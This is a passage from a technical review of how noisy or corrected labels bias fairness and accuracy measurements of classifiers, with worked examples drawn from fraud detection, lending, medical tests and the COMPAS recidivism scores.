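The harm comes from which 20 people the method chose. If it had picked them at random from the 100 true negatives, about 6 would have been among the 30 false alarms. The model would then have flagged about 24 of the remaining 80, and the measured FPR would have stayed at about 0.30. The reconstruction score is the same in both cases.

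A gap disappeared in this way in the neck scans that Juni and colleagues studied. They counted a segmentation as a success if its Dice score was above 0.8. On the expert masks, success rates differed by 4.8 percentage points between age groups and by 4.4 points between White and Black patients. On the machine masks, both differences were zero, because those masks came from a similar model and every prediction scored above 0.8 against them. The test set had only 76 scans, so the gaps on the expert masks came from a few patients, but the machine masks would have hidden larger gaps too.

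### Correcting the labels with the model under test

*FPR Estimation for Fraud Detection in the Presence of Class-Conditional Label Noise* (Tittelfitz, 2023) examines how shared errors affect the FPR. It assumes that every wrong label is an undetected fraud recorded as honest, and that the total number of frauds is known, for example from an expert check of a sample. The correction method changes honest labels to fraud labels until there are as many fraud labels as frauds. The corrected labels then contain equally many errors in each direction, because each honest case labeled as fraud leaves one fraud labeled as honest.

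Suppose 100 of 1,000 applications are fraudulent, and the corrected labels mark 20 of the frauds as honest and 20 honest applications as fraudulent. The model flags 80 of the 100 frauds and 45 of the 900 honest applications, so its true FPR is 5%. Its measured FPR depends on which of the mislabelled applications it flags.

| Honest applications labelled fraud that the model flags | Frauds labelled honest that the model flags | Measured FPR |
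|---|---|---|
| 1 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 6.7% |
| 5 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 5.0% |
| 20 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 3.3% |

The top row shows independent errors, where the group-rate formula applies and the measured FPR is too high. In the bottom row, the model shares the correction method's mistakes about honest applicants, and the measured FPR is too low. Tittelfitz proves that the direction of the error depends on which kind of mislabelled case the model flags more often. (The paper multiplies the difference between the two shares by the overall rate of fraud labels. Counting the cases shows that the multiplier should be the number of mistakes in each direction divided by the number of honest applications, but this doesn't change the direction.)

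Evaluators may correct the test labels with the scores of the model they are testing. The main theorem shows that, among correction methods that meet the same assumptions and make equally many mistakes, this one underestimates the FPR the most. It gives fraud labels to the applications with the highest scores, so the honest people it mislabels are the ones the model is most likely to flag. If the cut-off for flagging an application is at least as high as the cut-off for relabelling it, everyone the model flags has a fraud label and the measured FPR is zero.

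Tittelfitz tested this on account registrations at Amazon Web Services, where frauds discovered after a certain date counted as honest, and on public data sets with added errors. In one of these, a set of card payments, 30% of the fraud labels were changed to honest. The methods compared included relabeling with the tested model's own scores, relabeling with CleanLab, a software package that uses the same scores more cautiously, and taking a vote among weaker models, each trained on a separate part of the data.

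| Data | True FPR | No correction | CleanLab | Vote of separate models | Tested model's own scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registrations | 1% | 2.9% | 2.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Registrations | 8% | 11.7% | 11.2% | 7.4% | 5.9% |
| Card payments | 1% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Card payments | 8% | 8.7% | 8.4% | 8.1% | 7.7% |

The vote usually came closest to the true rate. But when the true FPR on the registrations was 1%, even the vote missed most of the false positives, although its models were trained on separate slices of the data.

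These experiments did not compare groups, but they matter for fairness because a correction that pushes every group's measured FPR towards zero also pushes the measured difference between groups towards zero, whatever the true rates are. This may explain why the three methods that tended to overstate AUC in the 2023 comparison also slightly understated discrimination at high noise rates.

### When the errors cancel

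The error in a measured gap is the difference between the two groups' errors, so the gap is correct when those errors are equal. Under the group-rate formula, the errors in FPR are equal when q × (TPR − FPR) is the same in both groups. For example, suppose q is 0.10 in each group, one group has a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2, and the other has 0.9 and 0.3. The corrected labels raise both measured FPRs by 0.06, to 0.26 and 0.36, so the measured gap is still 0.10.

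The same principle applies when a model fills in missing labels. For example, a lender learns whether applicants repay only if it approves their loans. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) analyses what happens when a model predicts the labels of rejected applicants and an evaluator uses those predictions to measure fairness. One of the paper's measures is the difference between groups in how often the lender correctly approves people who would repay or rejects those who would not.

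Suppose the predictions understate repayment among rejected applicants by ten percentage points in both groups, so rejections look justified more often than they are. If the lender rejects half of group A, its decisions for that group appear five points more accurate than they are (0.5 × 10). If it rejects a fifth of group B, its decisions for that group appear two points more accurate than they are. The predictions are equally biased for both groups but still create a three-point gap. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that the errors cancel only if the rejection rate multiplied by the average prediction error is the same in each group.

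They also warn that an algorithm trained to reduce the measured gap can exploit errors in the filled-in labels, for instance by changing whom it rejects, without reducing the true gap. Parikh and colleagues similarly warn that when masks are biased, trying to close the observed gap could widen the real one.

Cancelling errors in the two groups' FPRs may be one reason why the corrected test sets of Oliveira e Silva and colleagues gave a predictive equality difference close to the original even when the AUC was off. They calculated AUC for everyone together, so its error could not cancel between groups. But they report only the difference in FPR, not each group's rate, so readers can't tell whether two errors cancelled or both rates were right. Under positive bias, the injected errors would hardly have changed the FPRs anyway.

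Errors won't necessarily cancel on other data. They cancel when labels are about equally misleading in both groups, but people usually correct labels because they suspect that one group's are worse. A correction method would then have to even out that difference, and methods that learn from the biased labels can fail to.

The predictive equality difference is an absolute value, so it can be the same on the corrected and clean sets even when the group with the higher false positive rate (FPR) changes. Suppose the true FPR is 0.20 in group A and 0.30 in group B. Group B's corrected labels are right, but a third of group A's corrected negatives are truly positive, and the model's true positive rate for group A is 0.8. Group A's measured FPR is then 0.40. The difference is 0.10 on both sets, but group A wrongly appears to have the higher FPR on the corrected set. Reporting each group's FPR would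 reveal the reversal to anyone who could compare the two sets.

### Do risk scores mean the same thing in each group?

A risk score is calibrated if it matches how often the event happens. For example, of the people given a 30% risk of re-offending, 30% should turn out to re-offend. Judges and doctors who act on a score need it to mean the same risk for everyone, so auditors often check calibration separately for each group.

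In *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics* (2023), Adebayo, Hall and colleagues tested how sensitive that check is to wrong labels. They kept each model fixed, flipped up to 30% of the test labels at random, and measured the calibration error (the average difference between the model's confidence and its accuracy) for the largest and smallest groups. The tasks included predicting income, employment and health coverage from census records and detecting toxic comments.

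The smallest group's calibration error changed by a larger percentage than the largest group's on every data set. Across the study's results, the average change was about 1.5 times as large for the smallest group. In one income task, flipping 10% of the labels changed the calibration error by at least 20%.

This is notable because the flips did not favour either group. Adebayo and colleagues attribute the difference to size, since a few wrong labels matter more in a small group. Flipping a tenth of all labels will affect about five people in a group of 50, but by chance it could easily be two or eight. Two other causes may have contributed:

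- A percentage change looks larger for a group whose calibration error was small to begin with.
- Random flips disturb extreme scores the most. If 10% of labels are flipped, people with a true risk of 5% appear to have a risk of 14%, while those with a risk of 50% still appear to have 50%. A group with many very low scores will therefore look worse calibrated.

Adebayo and colleagues note that real label errors may do less harm than artificial ones. But errors left by a correction method could do more harm, since they may be concentrated in one group or coincide with the model's mistakes.

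Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi (2025), in *On Group Sufficiency Under Label Bias*, prove that a score that is equally calibrated across groups on biased labels is generally not equally calibrated on the true labels. They assume that the chance of a wrong label depends only on a person's group and true class.

Suppose police miss 40% of re-offenders in group A and 60% in group B, whatever their score, and never arrest anyone wrongly. If 24% of the people with a certain score are re-arrested in each group, the score looks equally calibrated for both. But the true re-offending rate at that score is 40% in group A (24% / 0.6) and 60% in group B (24% / 0.4), so the same score means a much higher risk in group B. Conversely, a score that was equally calibrated on the true labels would look biased on the re-arrest labels.

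The result has an exception, because different error rates can produce the same observed rate from the same true rate. Suppose 10% of true negatives and 30% of true positives are mislabeled in group A, and 20% and 40% in group B. A true rate of 50% then gives an observed rate of 40% in both groups. With two classes, this can happen at only one true rate for any given pair of groups, so the exception doesn't apply to a model whose scores separate people of different risk. If the error rates are the same in both groups, equal calibration on the faulty labels implies equal calibration on the true ones.

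Zhang and colleagues added errors to one group's labels in census income data, then used correct test labels to measure how far each group's calibration differed from the overall calibration. The average difference was 0.040 for a model trained on the faulty labels and 0.003 for one trained on the correct labels. Their best remedy for the same type of training reduced the 0.040 difference only to 0.033, even with the true error rates.

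Corrected labels can also make a model look equally calibrated across two groups when it isn't, whenever more errors remain in one group than in the other. They probably also violate the theorem's assumption, because correction methods are more likely to mislabel people with unusual features. We then can't use the theorem to predict how large the hidden difference will be, but equal calibration on the corrected labels is still no evidence of equal calibration on the true ones.

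### Correcting towards a view of what is fair

Some correction methods aim for a particular outcome. Fair-OBNC, for example, changes a label only if doing so brings the groups' shares of positive labels closer together. An evaluator who corrects test labels this way assumes that the groups should have similar shares, then uses the corrected labels to judge whether a model is fair.

In some cases that assumption is reasonable. If two groups use drugs equally often but police arrest one of them more, the difference in arrests is an error in the labels, and removing it makes the labels more accurate on average. Blum and Stangl (2019) show in *Recovering from Biased Data* that an assumption of this kind can even improve a classifier's accuracy. In their model, the best possible classifier accepts the same share of each group and is equally accurate for both, but some qualified people in group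 B are labeled unqualified.

Suppose 90% of the people the best classifier would accept from group B are qualified, but half of those qualified people are labelled unqualified. Only 45% of the acceptances then look correct, so a model trained in the ordinary way makes fewer apparent mistakes by rejecting everyone in the group. Requiring equal TPRs on the biased labels rules this out. The best classifier still meets the requirement, because mislabelling a random half of the qualified people doesn't change the share it accepts among the rest. Blum and Stangl prove that, under certain limits on the errors and the size of group B, training with this requirement finds the best classifier.

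This supports using a fairness assumption when independent evidence backs it, but is weaker support for balancing labels. Blum and Stangl constrained the model and left the labels unchanged. Equal TPRs worked under broader conditions than demographic parity did, and demographic parity is closer to the goal of Fair-OBNC. They also acknowledge that assuming equal true rates may not be realistic in every setting.

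When the true rates differ between groups, balancing the labels can penalize a perfect model. Suppose 30 of 100 older patients and 10 of 100 younger patients have a disease, and the original labels are right. A correction method designed to equalize the rates changes the labels of ten older patients from sick to healthy and of ten younger patients from healthy to sick. The table compares a model that diagnoses everyone correctly with one that reproduces the balanced labels.

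| Measure | Perfect model | Model that reproduces the balanced labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on true labels | 100% | 90% |
| Accuracy on balanced labels | 90% | 100% |
| Equal opportunity gap on balanced labels | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Predictive equality difference on balanced labels | 0.125 | 0.00 |

On the balanced test set, the perfect model appears to miss half of the sick younger patients and to raise false alarms about older patients. The other model looks flawless, although it misses a third of the older patients who are really sick.

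Balanced labels also hide a conflict between fairness measures. Zhang and colleagues note that when true rates differ between groups, a risk score generally can't have both equal calibration and equal error rates. An evaluator using a test set that gives every group the same rate may not realize that they have to choose between the two.

Even if the groups' true rates are equal, balancing corrects the number of positive labels but can leave them on the wrong people. Suppose groups A and B each have 40 true positives among 100 people, but only 24 of those in group B are labeled positive. The correction method adds 16 positive labels in group B, 10 to true positives and 6 to true negatives. Both groups now have 40 positive labels, but 6 true positives in group B are still labeled negative.

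Now suppose the model's true FPR is 20% in both groups, so it flags 12 of the 60 true negatives in group B. If these include all 6 who were wrongly labeled positive, and the model also flags one of the 6 hidden positives, then it flags 7 of the 60 people labeled negative. Its measured FPR is about 12% for group B and 20% for group A, so the correction has created a false gap even though its assumption about fairness was true.

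A score on a balanced test set therefore measures how well the model agrees with labels that treat the groups as equally likely to be positive. That can be a legitimate standard. An employer might decide that a fair hiring process would select similar shares of two groups even if their schooling was unequal, and want to know how far a model departs from that goal. But the score then measures compliance with a policy, so calling it accuracy would be misleading.

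The result is even less informative if the same method also balanced the training labels, since a small gap may only show that the model learned the rule used to build the test. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues suggest building other definitions of fairness into label correction, which could cause the same problem for whichever definition an auditor wants to measure. Publishing each group's share of positive labels before and after correction would let readers see how much of the result came from the assumption.

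## Is it better to estimate the hidden labels than to replace them?

A corrected label is a guess, but scoring a model against it means treating the guess as certain. If someone has an 80% chance of being truly positive, a correction method marks them positive, and the score leaves out the 20% chance that they are negative. An evaluator can instead use the probabilities to estimate how the model would score on the true labels. If the probabilities are right, this estimate is right on average, whereas scores on replaced labels can still be wrong. But an evaluator with only biased labels needs assumptions to get the probabilities, and different assumptions can fit the same data equally well.

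### Three ways to use a probability

Anchlia and Choi (2023), in *A Probabilistic Approach to Fairness under Label Bias*, work with the probability that a person's true label is positive, given the person's features, group and observed label. This probability, w, treats the observed label as evidence that may be unreliable. They use it in three ways:

- Thresholding gives a positive label to everyone with a w of at least 0.5 and a negative label to everyone else. It is a form of label correction.
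- Sampling draws each label at random, so a person with a w of 0.8 gets a positive label in about 80 of 100 draws. The evaluator scores the model on each set of drawn labels and averages the results.
- Weighting changes no labels. It counts each person as a fraction w of a positive case and 1 − w of a negative one.

For n people, the weighted estimate of accuracy is

accuracy = (sum of w over people the model flags + sum of 1 − w over everyone else) / n

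For a group of m people, of whom a share π should be truly positive, the estimated rates are

TPR = (sum of w over flagged people in the group) / (m × π)

FPR = (sum of 1 − w over flagged people in the group) / (m × (1 − π))

Suppose a model flags ten people who all have a w of 0.8. About eight of them are truly positive, so the model is right about eight times. Weighting also gives eight (10 × 0.8), and sampling produces eight positive labels on average. Sampling gives some of those labels to the wrong people, but it mislabels about as many true positives as true negatives, so the errors cancel. Thresholding labels all ten positive, so the model appears to be right ten times. The two labeling errors are in the same direction, and both are shared errors.

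If the model had left these ten people unflagged, thresholding would understate its accuracy by counting none of those predictions as correct instead of two. But a reasonably good model usually predicts the more probable label, so thresholding will usually overstate its accuracy.

Sampling and weighting give correct estimates even when individual values of w are wrong, as long as the errors average out, within each group, among the people the model flags and among those it doesn't. But they require that the tested model has no useful information that the calculation of w left out. Suppose a model with an extra feature flags exactly the eight true positives among the ten people with w = 0.8. Its true accuracy is 100%, but the weighted estimate is (8 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.2) / 10, or 68%.

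### Two hundred people

Anchlia and Choi illustrate the problem with two groups of 100 people, each person described by a single yes-or-no feature. In each group, 40 people are truly positive. The model flags everyone who has the feature.

| Group | Has the feature | Observed label | People | Truly positive | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Positive | 35 | 30 | 0.86 |
| A | Yes | Negative | 35 | 0 | 0 |
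| A | No | Positive | 20 | 10 | 0.50 |
| A | No | Negative | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | Yes | Positive | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| B | Yes | Negative | 20 | 10 | 0.50 |
| B | No | Positive | 20 | 10 | 0.50 |
| B | No | Negative | 40 | 0 | 0 |

Weighting reproduces the true results exactly. In group A, for example, the weights of the flagged people add up to 30, and dividing that by the 40 expected positives gives a TPR of 0.75. Thresholding is less stable because w is exactly 0.5 in three rows, so the results depend on whether a tie counts as positive.

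| Measure | True labels | Observed labels | Weighting | Thresholding, ties positive | Thresholding, ties negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65% | 52.5% | 65% | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| TPR, group A | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| TPR, group B | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| FPR, group A | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| FPR, group B | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

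Anchlia and Choi write that the model satisfies equalized odds on the true labels, but it satisfies only equal opportunity, because the TPRs match while the FPRs differ by 0.50. Their main point still holds, because the observed labels create a TPR gap of 0.14 that is absent on the true labels.

Sampled labels would match the true ones for about 81% of people, compared with 82.5% for both the observed and the thresholded labels. But only the sampled labels would give the right accuracy on average, so an evaluator who chose the labels that matched the true ones most often would get a biased estimate of accuracy.

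### Results on synthetic data

Anchlia and Choi tested the three approaches by scoring four models on synthetic data with known true labels. Two were ordinary logistic regressions, one trained on the true labels and one on the observed labels. The other two used fairness methods on the observed labels, one constraining the model towards equalized odds and the other reweighting the training items. The table shows the average accuracy over ten runs on data with ten features.

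| Scored on | Trained on true labels | Trained on observed labels | Constrained | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 0.721 | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.602 |
| Observed labels | 0.613 | 0.642 | 0.635 | 0.624 |
| Thresholded labels | 0.731 | 0.622 | 0.681 | 0.621 |
| Sampled labels | 0.711 | 0.609 | 0.664 | 0.610 |
| Weighting | 0.710 | 0.609 | 0.664 | 0.610 |

When scored on the observed labels, the model trained on true labels appears to be the worst, and the model trained on the observed labels appears to be the best. All three uses of w rank the model trained on true labels first. Thresholding overstates the accuracy of all four models by one to two percentage points. This is about as large as the variation between runs, but the same thing happens for all four models on data with 20 features and on data with 30.

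The equal opportunity gaps were as follows.

| Scored on | Trained on true labels | Trained on observed labels | Constrained | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 0.197 | 0.494 | 0.094 | 0.052 |
| Observed labels | 0.041 | 0.445 | 0.090 | 0.020 |
| Thresholded labels | 0.195 | 0.496 | 0.104 | 0.055 |
| Sampled labels | 0.174 | 0.490 | 0.093 | 0.047 |
| Weighting | 0.170 | 0.488 | 0.079 | 0.043 |

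The observed labels understate the gap for every model, including on the larger data sets. For the model trained on true labels, they understate it by about four fifths.

Sampling has no clear advantage over thresholding for estimating the equal opportunity gap. Across the three data sets, thresholding came closer to the true gap in 7 of 12 comparisons, probably because it distorts both groups' TPRs in the same direction, so much of the error cancels in the difference. The case for sampling and weighting is therefore stronger for accuracy than for fairness gaps, at least on these data.

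The thresholded labels matched the true ones 90% of the time with 10 features and 94% with 20 or 30. Anchlia and Choi don't report how many of the observed labels were correct, so the size of the improvement is unknown. But a logistic regression trained on the thresholded labels had a true accuracy of 0.720, almost the same as one trained on the true labels.

### Where the probabilities come from

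Anchlia and Choi calculate w with FairPC, a method that Choi, Dang and Van den Broeck (2020) introduced in *Group Fairness by Probabilistic Modeling with Latent Fair Decisions*. FairPC treats the true label as a hidden variable and looks for the probabilities that best explain the data. It stores them in a probabilistic circuit, a network of sums and products that makes w quick to calculate for each person.

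FairPC assumes that the true label is independent of group, so the same share of each group is truly positive. It also assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on a person's group and true label.

Choi and colleagues explain that they need the second assumption because, without it, the hidden label could take almost any form and the model would fit the data just as well. Training could even produce a hidden label unrelated to the features, which would make w useless.

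The 200-person example breaks the second assumption. In group A, 5 of the 40 true negatives with the feature (12.5%) are wrongly labeled positive, compared with 10 of the 20 without it (50%). The weighted estimates were right because the example supplies the correct w. FairPC cannot represent this pattern of errors, so it could not be relied on to recover those values.

Even when both assumptions hold, they may not determine the true labels. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 people, half with high scores and half with low ones. In group A, 80% of high scorers and 40% of low scorers have positive observed labels. In group B, the figures are 60% and 20%. At least three explanations fit these numbers exactly, and each gives a different audit result for a model that flags all high scorers.

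| Explanation | Truly positive, A and B | TPR, A and B | FPR, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labels are right | 60% and 40% | 0.67 and 0.75 | 0.25 and 0.33 |
| A third of group B's true positives have negative labels | 60% and 60% | 0.67 and 0.75 | 0.25 and 0.13 |
| A third of group A's true negatives have positive labels | 40% and 40% | 0.88 and 0.75 | 0.25 and 0.33 |

FairPC rules out the first explanation because the groups' true rates differ under it. The other two satisfy both of FairPC's assumptions but differ on which group has the higher TPR and which has the higher FPR. With many features, the structure of the learned circuit may favour one explanation, but that isn't evidence that it is true.

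Like Fair-OBNC, FairPC starts from a view of what is fair. If the first explanation is right, FairPC can make the groups equal only by inferring label errors that don't exist. *Fair Learning with Biased Labels*, a 2026 paper on training, assumes that an ideal, unbiased set of labels exists and that group-dependent errors have corrupted it, and calls this assumption a "worldview".

The synthetic data appear to satisfy both of FairPC's assumptions by construction. Choi and colleagues describe the observed labels as fair labels with added bias, and define fair labels as independent of group. Anchlia and Choi, who used the same kind of data, describe the added bias as group-dependent. Their results therefore show that the estimates can be close when the assumptions hold, but not how close they are when the true rates differ between groups or when some people in a group are more likely to be mislabelled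 than others.

### Results without true labels

Anchlia and Choi also applied the method to Adult (census records on income) and COMPAS (records on re-offending), neither of which has true labels. The thresholded labels matched the observed ones for 97% of people in Adult and 98% in COMPAS. The researchers take this as a sign that the inferred labels are reliable, but a method that changed no labels would match 100% of them.

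The table shows the results for the logistic regression trained on observed labels.

| Scored on | Adult, accuracy | Adult, equalized odds gap | COMPAS, accuracy | COMPAS, equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed labels | 0.836 | 0.25 | 0.882 | 0.25 |
| Thresholded labels | 0.823 | 0.31 | 0.894 | 0.28 |
| Sampled labels | 0.808 | 0.39 | 0.890 | 0.25 |
| Weighting | 0.808 | 0.46 | 0.890 | 0.25 |

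On Adult, the measured gap nearly doubles between the first row and the last. We can't tell from these data whether the observed labels miss almost half of the discrimination or FairPC is counting a real difference in income between men and women as label error.

The choice also matters for picking a model. On Adult's observed labels, the reweighted model had a smaller equalized odds gap than the constrained one (0.06 against 0.10). With weighting, the reweighted model had the larger gap (0.23 against 0.19).

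The difference between sampling and weighting on Adult is a warning sign. Both use the same w and their accuracy estimates agree, so their gap estimates should roughly agree too. The likely cause is the denominator in the TPR formula. Sampling divides by the number of positive labels drawn in each group, whereas weighting divides by the model's expected number, and FairPC's expected share of positives is the same for men and women. If the men's weights add up to 30% of the number of men but the formula uses 25%, the men's TPR comes out a fifth too high. The estimates for individuals would then contradict the assumption that both sexes have the same true rate.

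An evaluator can run this check without true labels by comparing the average w in each group with the share that the model assumes. A mismatch shows that the model fits badly, but the assumptions can still be false when the two match, as the example of the high and low scorers shows.

### Labels that nobody recorded

Some labels are missing altogether, such as whether a lender's rejected applicants would have repaid. The lender could measure fairness among approved applicants only, but Valdrighi and colleagues show that this cannot work for equal opportunity, which compares TPRs across groups. Among applicants who would repay, the TPR is the share the lender approves. If the sample includes only approved applicants, the TPR is 100% in every group, so the measured gap is always zero.

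The alternative is to impute the missing labels from a model's predictions. Valdrighi and colleagues draw each label at random, using the model's predicted probability for that applicant. Whether this works depends on how accurate those probabilities are for rejected applicants, whose outcomes are unknown.

Suppose two groups each have 100 applicants, 60 of whom would repay. The lender approves 50 people in each group, and 40 of them repay. The true TPR is 40 out of 60, or 0.67, in both groups. The predictions are correct for all 20 rejected applicants in group A who would repay, but for only 10 of the 20 in group B. Group B then appears to have 50 people who would repay instead of 60, so its measured TPR is 40 out of 50, or 0.80. The measured gap of 0.13 comes entirely from the 10 rejected applicants in group B whose imputed labels are wrong.

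Valdrighi and colleagues limit this error by estimating how wrong the predictions are for rejected applicants. They compare predictions with outcomes for approved applicants and give more weight to those who resemble rejected ones. If the lender approves one in five applicants with a certain profile, each approved applicant also represents four rejected ones. This works only if everyone the lender might reject also had some chance of approval, because the lender has no outcomes for the kinds of applicants it always rejects.

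The researchers used this estimate to train a lending policy in a simulation. The policy's true equal opportunity gap was at most 0.05. Three other algorithms designed to limit the gap measured it only among approved applicants, and their true gaps were 0.30 to 0.41.

The method requires correct labels for the approved applicants. Label bias is harder to handle because any recorded label may be wrong, so the predictions can't be reliably checked against any group's labels.

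### Three labellers with independent errors

FairPC has two sources of evidence about each true label: the features and the observed label. With three sources whose errors are independent, an evaluator no longer needs to assume that the groups have equal true rates. Latent class models use this idea to estimate how accurate several labellers are from the pattern of their agreements. According to *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2023), Dawid and Skene published a version in 1979 that used doctors' decisions to evaluate the doctors.

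Suppose three labellers judge the same items, and each is as accurate on positives as on negatives. The first two agree on 74% of items, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. Let J be a labeller's accuracy doubled, minus 1, so J is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfection. If the errors are independent, doubling a pair's agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives the product of their J values:

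- J₁ × J₂ = 0.48
- J₁ × J₃ = 0.32
- J₂ × J₃ = 0.24

Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives J₁² = 0.64, so J₁ is 0.8 and the first labeller is 90% accurate. The same steps give 80% for the second and 70% for the third. With two labellers there would be only one product, and many pairs of accuracies could produce it.

The method also works when labellers have different accuracies on positives and negatives. The seven unknowns are then the share of true positives and two accuracies for each labeller. Three labellers can vote in eight ways, and the shares of items with each pattern must add up to 100%, which leaves seven independent figures. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Pantridge and colleagues, 2020) proves that exactly two solutions fit these figures, one of which is true. The other swaps the meanings of "positive"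 and "negative". In the example, it makes the three labellers 10%, 20% and 30% accurate. An evaluator can usually rule it out by assuming that labellers do better than chance.

Replacing the hidden labels with the majority vote gives worse results than estimating them. When the majority vote is treated as correct, the three labellers appear to be 89%, 85% and 77% accurate, although the true figures are 90%, 80% and 70%. The two weaker labellers score too high because their own votes help decide the majority.

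A medical example shows a larger difference. Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies*, consider a disease that 10% of people have and a new test that detects 90% of cases and correctly clears 90% of healthy people. Two existing tests each detect 60% of cases and clear 95% of healthy people. If all errors are independent, their formulas give these results for the share of cases that the new test appears to detect:

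| Method | Apparent detection rate |
|---|---|
| Treat one existing test as the truth | 56% |
| Use the second existing test to settle disagreements between the new test and the first | 94% |
| Latent class model | 90% |

Settling disagreements between a new test and the first one is a form of label correction. It overstates the new test's detection rate because the labels used to score that test depend partly on its own results. When both tests make the same mistake, nobody checks the result.

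### When labellers share their mistakes

The latent class model gives the right answer only if the labellers' errors are independent given the true label. Suppose three labellers are each 80% accurate, but the first two tend to make the same mistakes, while the third errs independently. The first two agree with each other on 86% of items, and each agrees with the third on 68%. The model then estimates accuracies of 92% for the first two and 71% for the third, because it counts the first two's agreement on wrong labels as evidence of their accuracy.

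Subtil and colleagues find the same pattern for medical tests. When a new test's errors are positively correlated with those of an existing test, a model that ignores the correlation overstates both how many cases the new test detects and how many healthy people it clears. Negative correlation has the opposite effect. When the disease is rare, correlated errors among healthy people distort these estimates more than correlated errors among the sick, because there are many more healthy people.

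Adding the correlation to the model doesn't solve the problem. If the errors are independent, a model that assumes correlation gives results that are wrong in the opposite direction. Subtil and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that models with different patterns of correlation can fit the same data equally well and still give different accuracy estimates.

Sometimes the estimated accuracies show that the labellers' errors are correlated. If three labellers, compared in pairs, agree on 90%, 70% and 60% of items, the calculation gives one of them an accuracy of 113%, which is impossible. Corrada-Emmanuel uses such failures to reject sets of labellers. A majority vote can't expose correlated errors this way, because it always produces accuracies between 0% and 100%, however wrong they are. But plausible estimates can still be wrong, as the 92% and 71% show.

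A fourth labeller allows another check, because there are four ways to choose three of the four labellers, and the four sets of estimates should agree. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues conjecture that full agreement means the errors are uncorrelated, but they have not proved this for labels with two classes.

In experiments on Adult and two other data sets, Corrada-Emmanuel tried to make three classifiers' errors independent by training each on different features and items. After he rejected the sets that gave impossible or suspicious answers, the remaining estimates were sometimes within 1% of the truth. But even small correlations between the errors could cause problems.

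Independence is especially hard to achieve with biased labels. An evaluator might use the observed label and the predictions of two correction methods as the three labellers, but both methods would have been trained on the observed labels. Three human annotators could share the same prejudice. If two of them underrate group B and the third doesn't, the model may well estimate a higher error rate for the third. Estimating error rates separately for each group doesn't help, because the two annotators still make the same mistakes within group B.

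## What can be said without assuming which labels are wrong?

Model-based estimates of the hidden labels rest on assumptions, such as equal true rates or independent errors, that the data cannot confirm. An evaluator can instead assume only how many labels are wrong and work out the range of results that would fit the data. Fogliato and colleagues proposed a sensitivity analysis of this kind for risk assessment tools in 2020. Its simplest form assumes that police missed some re-offenders but arrested nobody wrongly. These missed re-offenders are hidden positives, and α now stands for their share of a group.

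### From four counts to a range

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores a defendant's risk of re-offending from 1 to 10. The news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests over the next two years, treating a score of 5 or more as high risk. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives these counts for white defendants:

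| | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest | 1,139 | 349 |
| New arrest | 461 | 505 |

For white defendants, the observed FPR is 349 out of 1,488, or 0.23. The false negative rate (FNR), the share of positive people whom the tool fails to flag, is 461 out of 966, or 0.48. For Black defendants, the FPR is 0.45 and the FNR is 0.28. Measured against the arrest labels, COMPAS wrongly flagged a larger share of Black defendants who did not re-offend and missed a larger share of white re-offenders.

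A hidden positive sits in the upper row of the table but belongs in the lower one. Let H be the number of hidden positives, which is α times the size of the group, and let h be the number of them whom the tool rated high risk. Moving them all down a row gives

true FPR = (349 − h) / (1,488 − H)

true FNR = (461 + H − h) / (966 + H)

For a fixed H, both error rates depend only on h. They are lowest when the tool flagged every hidden positive (h = H), because those apparent false alarms were all correct, and highest when it flagged none of them (h = 0). These limits hold as long as each cell in the upper row contains at least H people.

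### Could the racial gap vanish?

Fogliato and colleagues consider the case where white and Black defendants re-offend at the same rate. To keep the example simple, they assume the labels of Black defendants are correct. In ProPublica's data, 39% of white defendants and 51% of Black defendants had a new arrest, so equal rates would require an α of 0.12 among white defendants, or about 296 hidden re-offenders.

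| Hidden re-offenders rated high risk | White FPR | FPR gap | White FNR | FNR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed labels | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| 0 of 296 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| 69 of 296 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| 155 of 296 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| 296 of 296 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.09 |

No matter who the hidden re-offenders are, the FPR gap is at least 0.16 and the FNR gap is at least 0.09, so neither gap can be zero or change sign.

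Fogliato and colleagues report that for most arrangements the gaps would be larger than the observed ones. The FPR gap is larger if COMPAS flagged at least 70 of the 296, and the FNR gap is larger if it flagged fewer than 155. At least one gap is therefore always larger than observed, and both are if COMPAS flagged between 70 and 154. "Most" here means most of the possible values of h, which are not necessarily the likeliest ones. But the researchers think a smaller FNR gap is unlikely, because it would require COMPAS to have recognised hidden re-offenders better than those whom police caught.

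Because α is itself a guess, one can also calculate how many hidden positives would overturn a finding. To close the FPR gap, about 710 white defendants would have to be hidden re-offenders, all of them rated low risk. White defendants would then have re-offended at a rate of 68%, far above the 51% for Black defendants. No number of hidden re-offenders could close the FNR gap. Even if all 349 white defendants rated high risk but recorded as not re-offending had in fact re-offended, the white FNR would still be 0.35, above the Black FNR.

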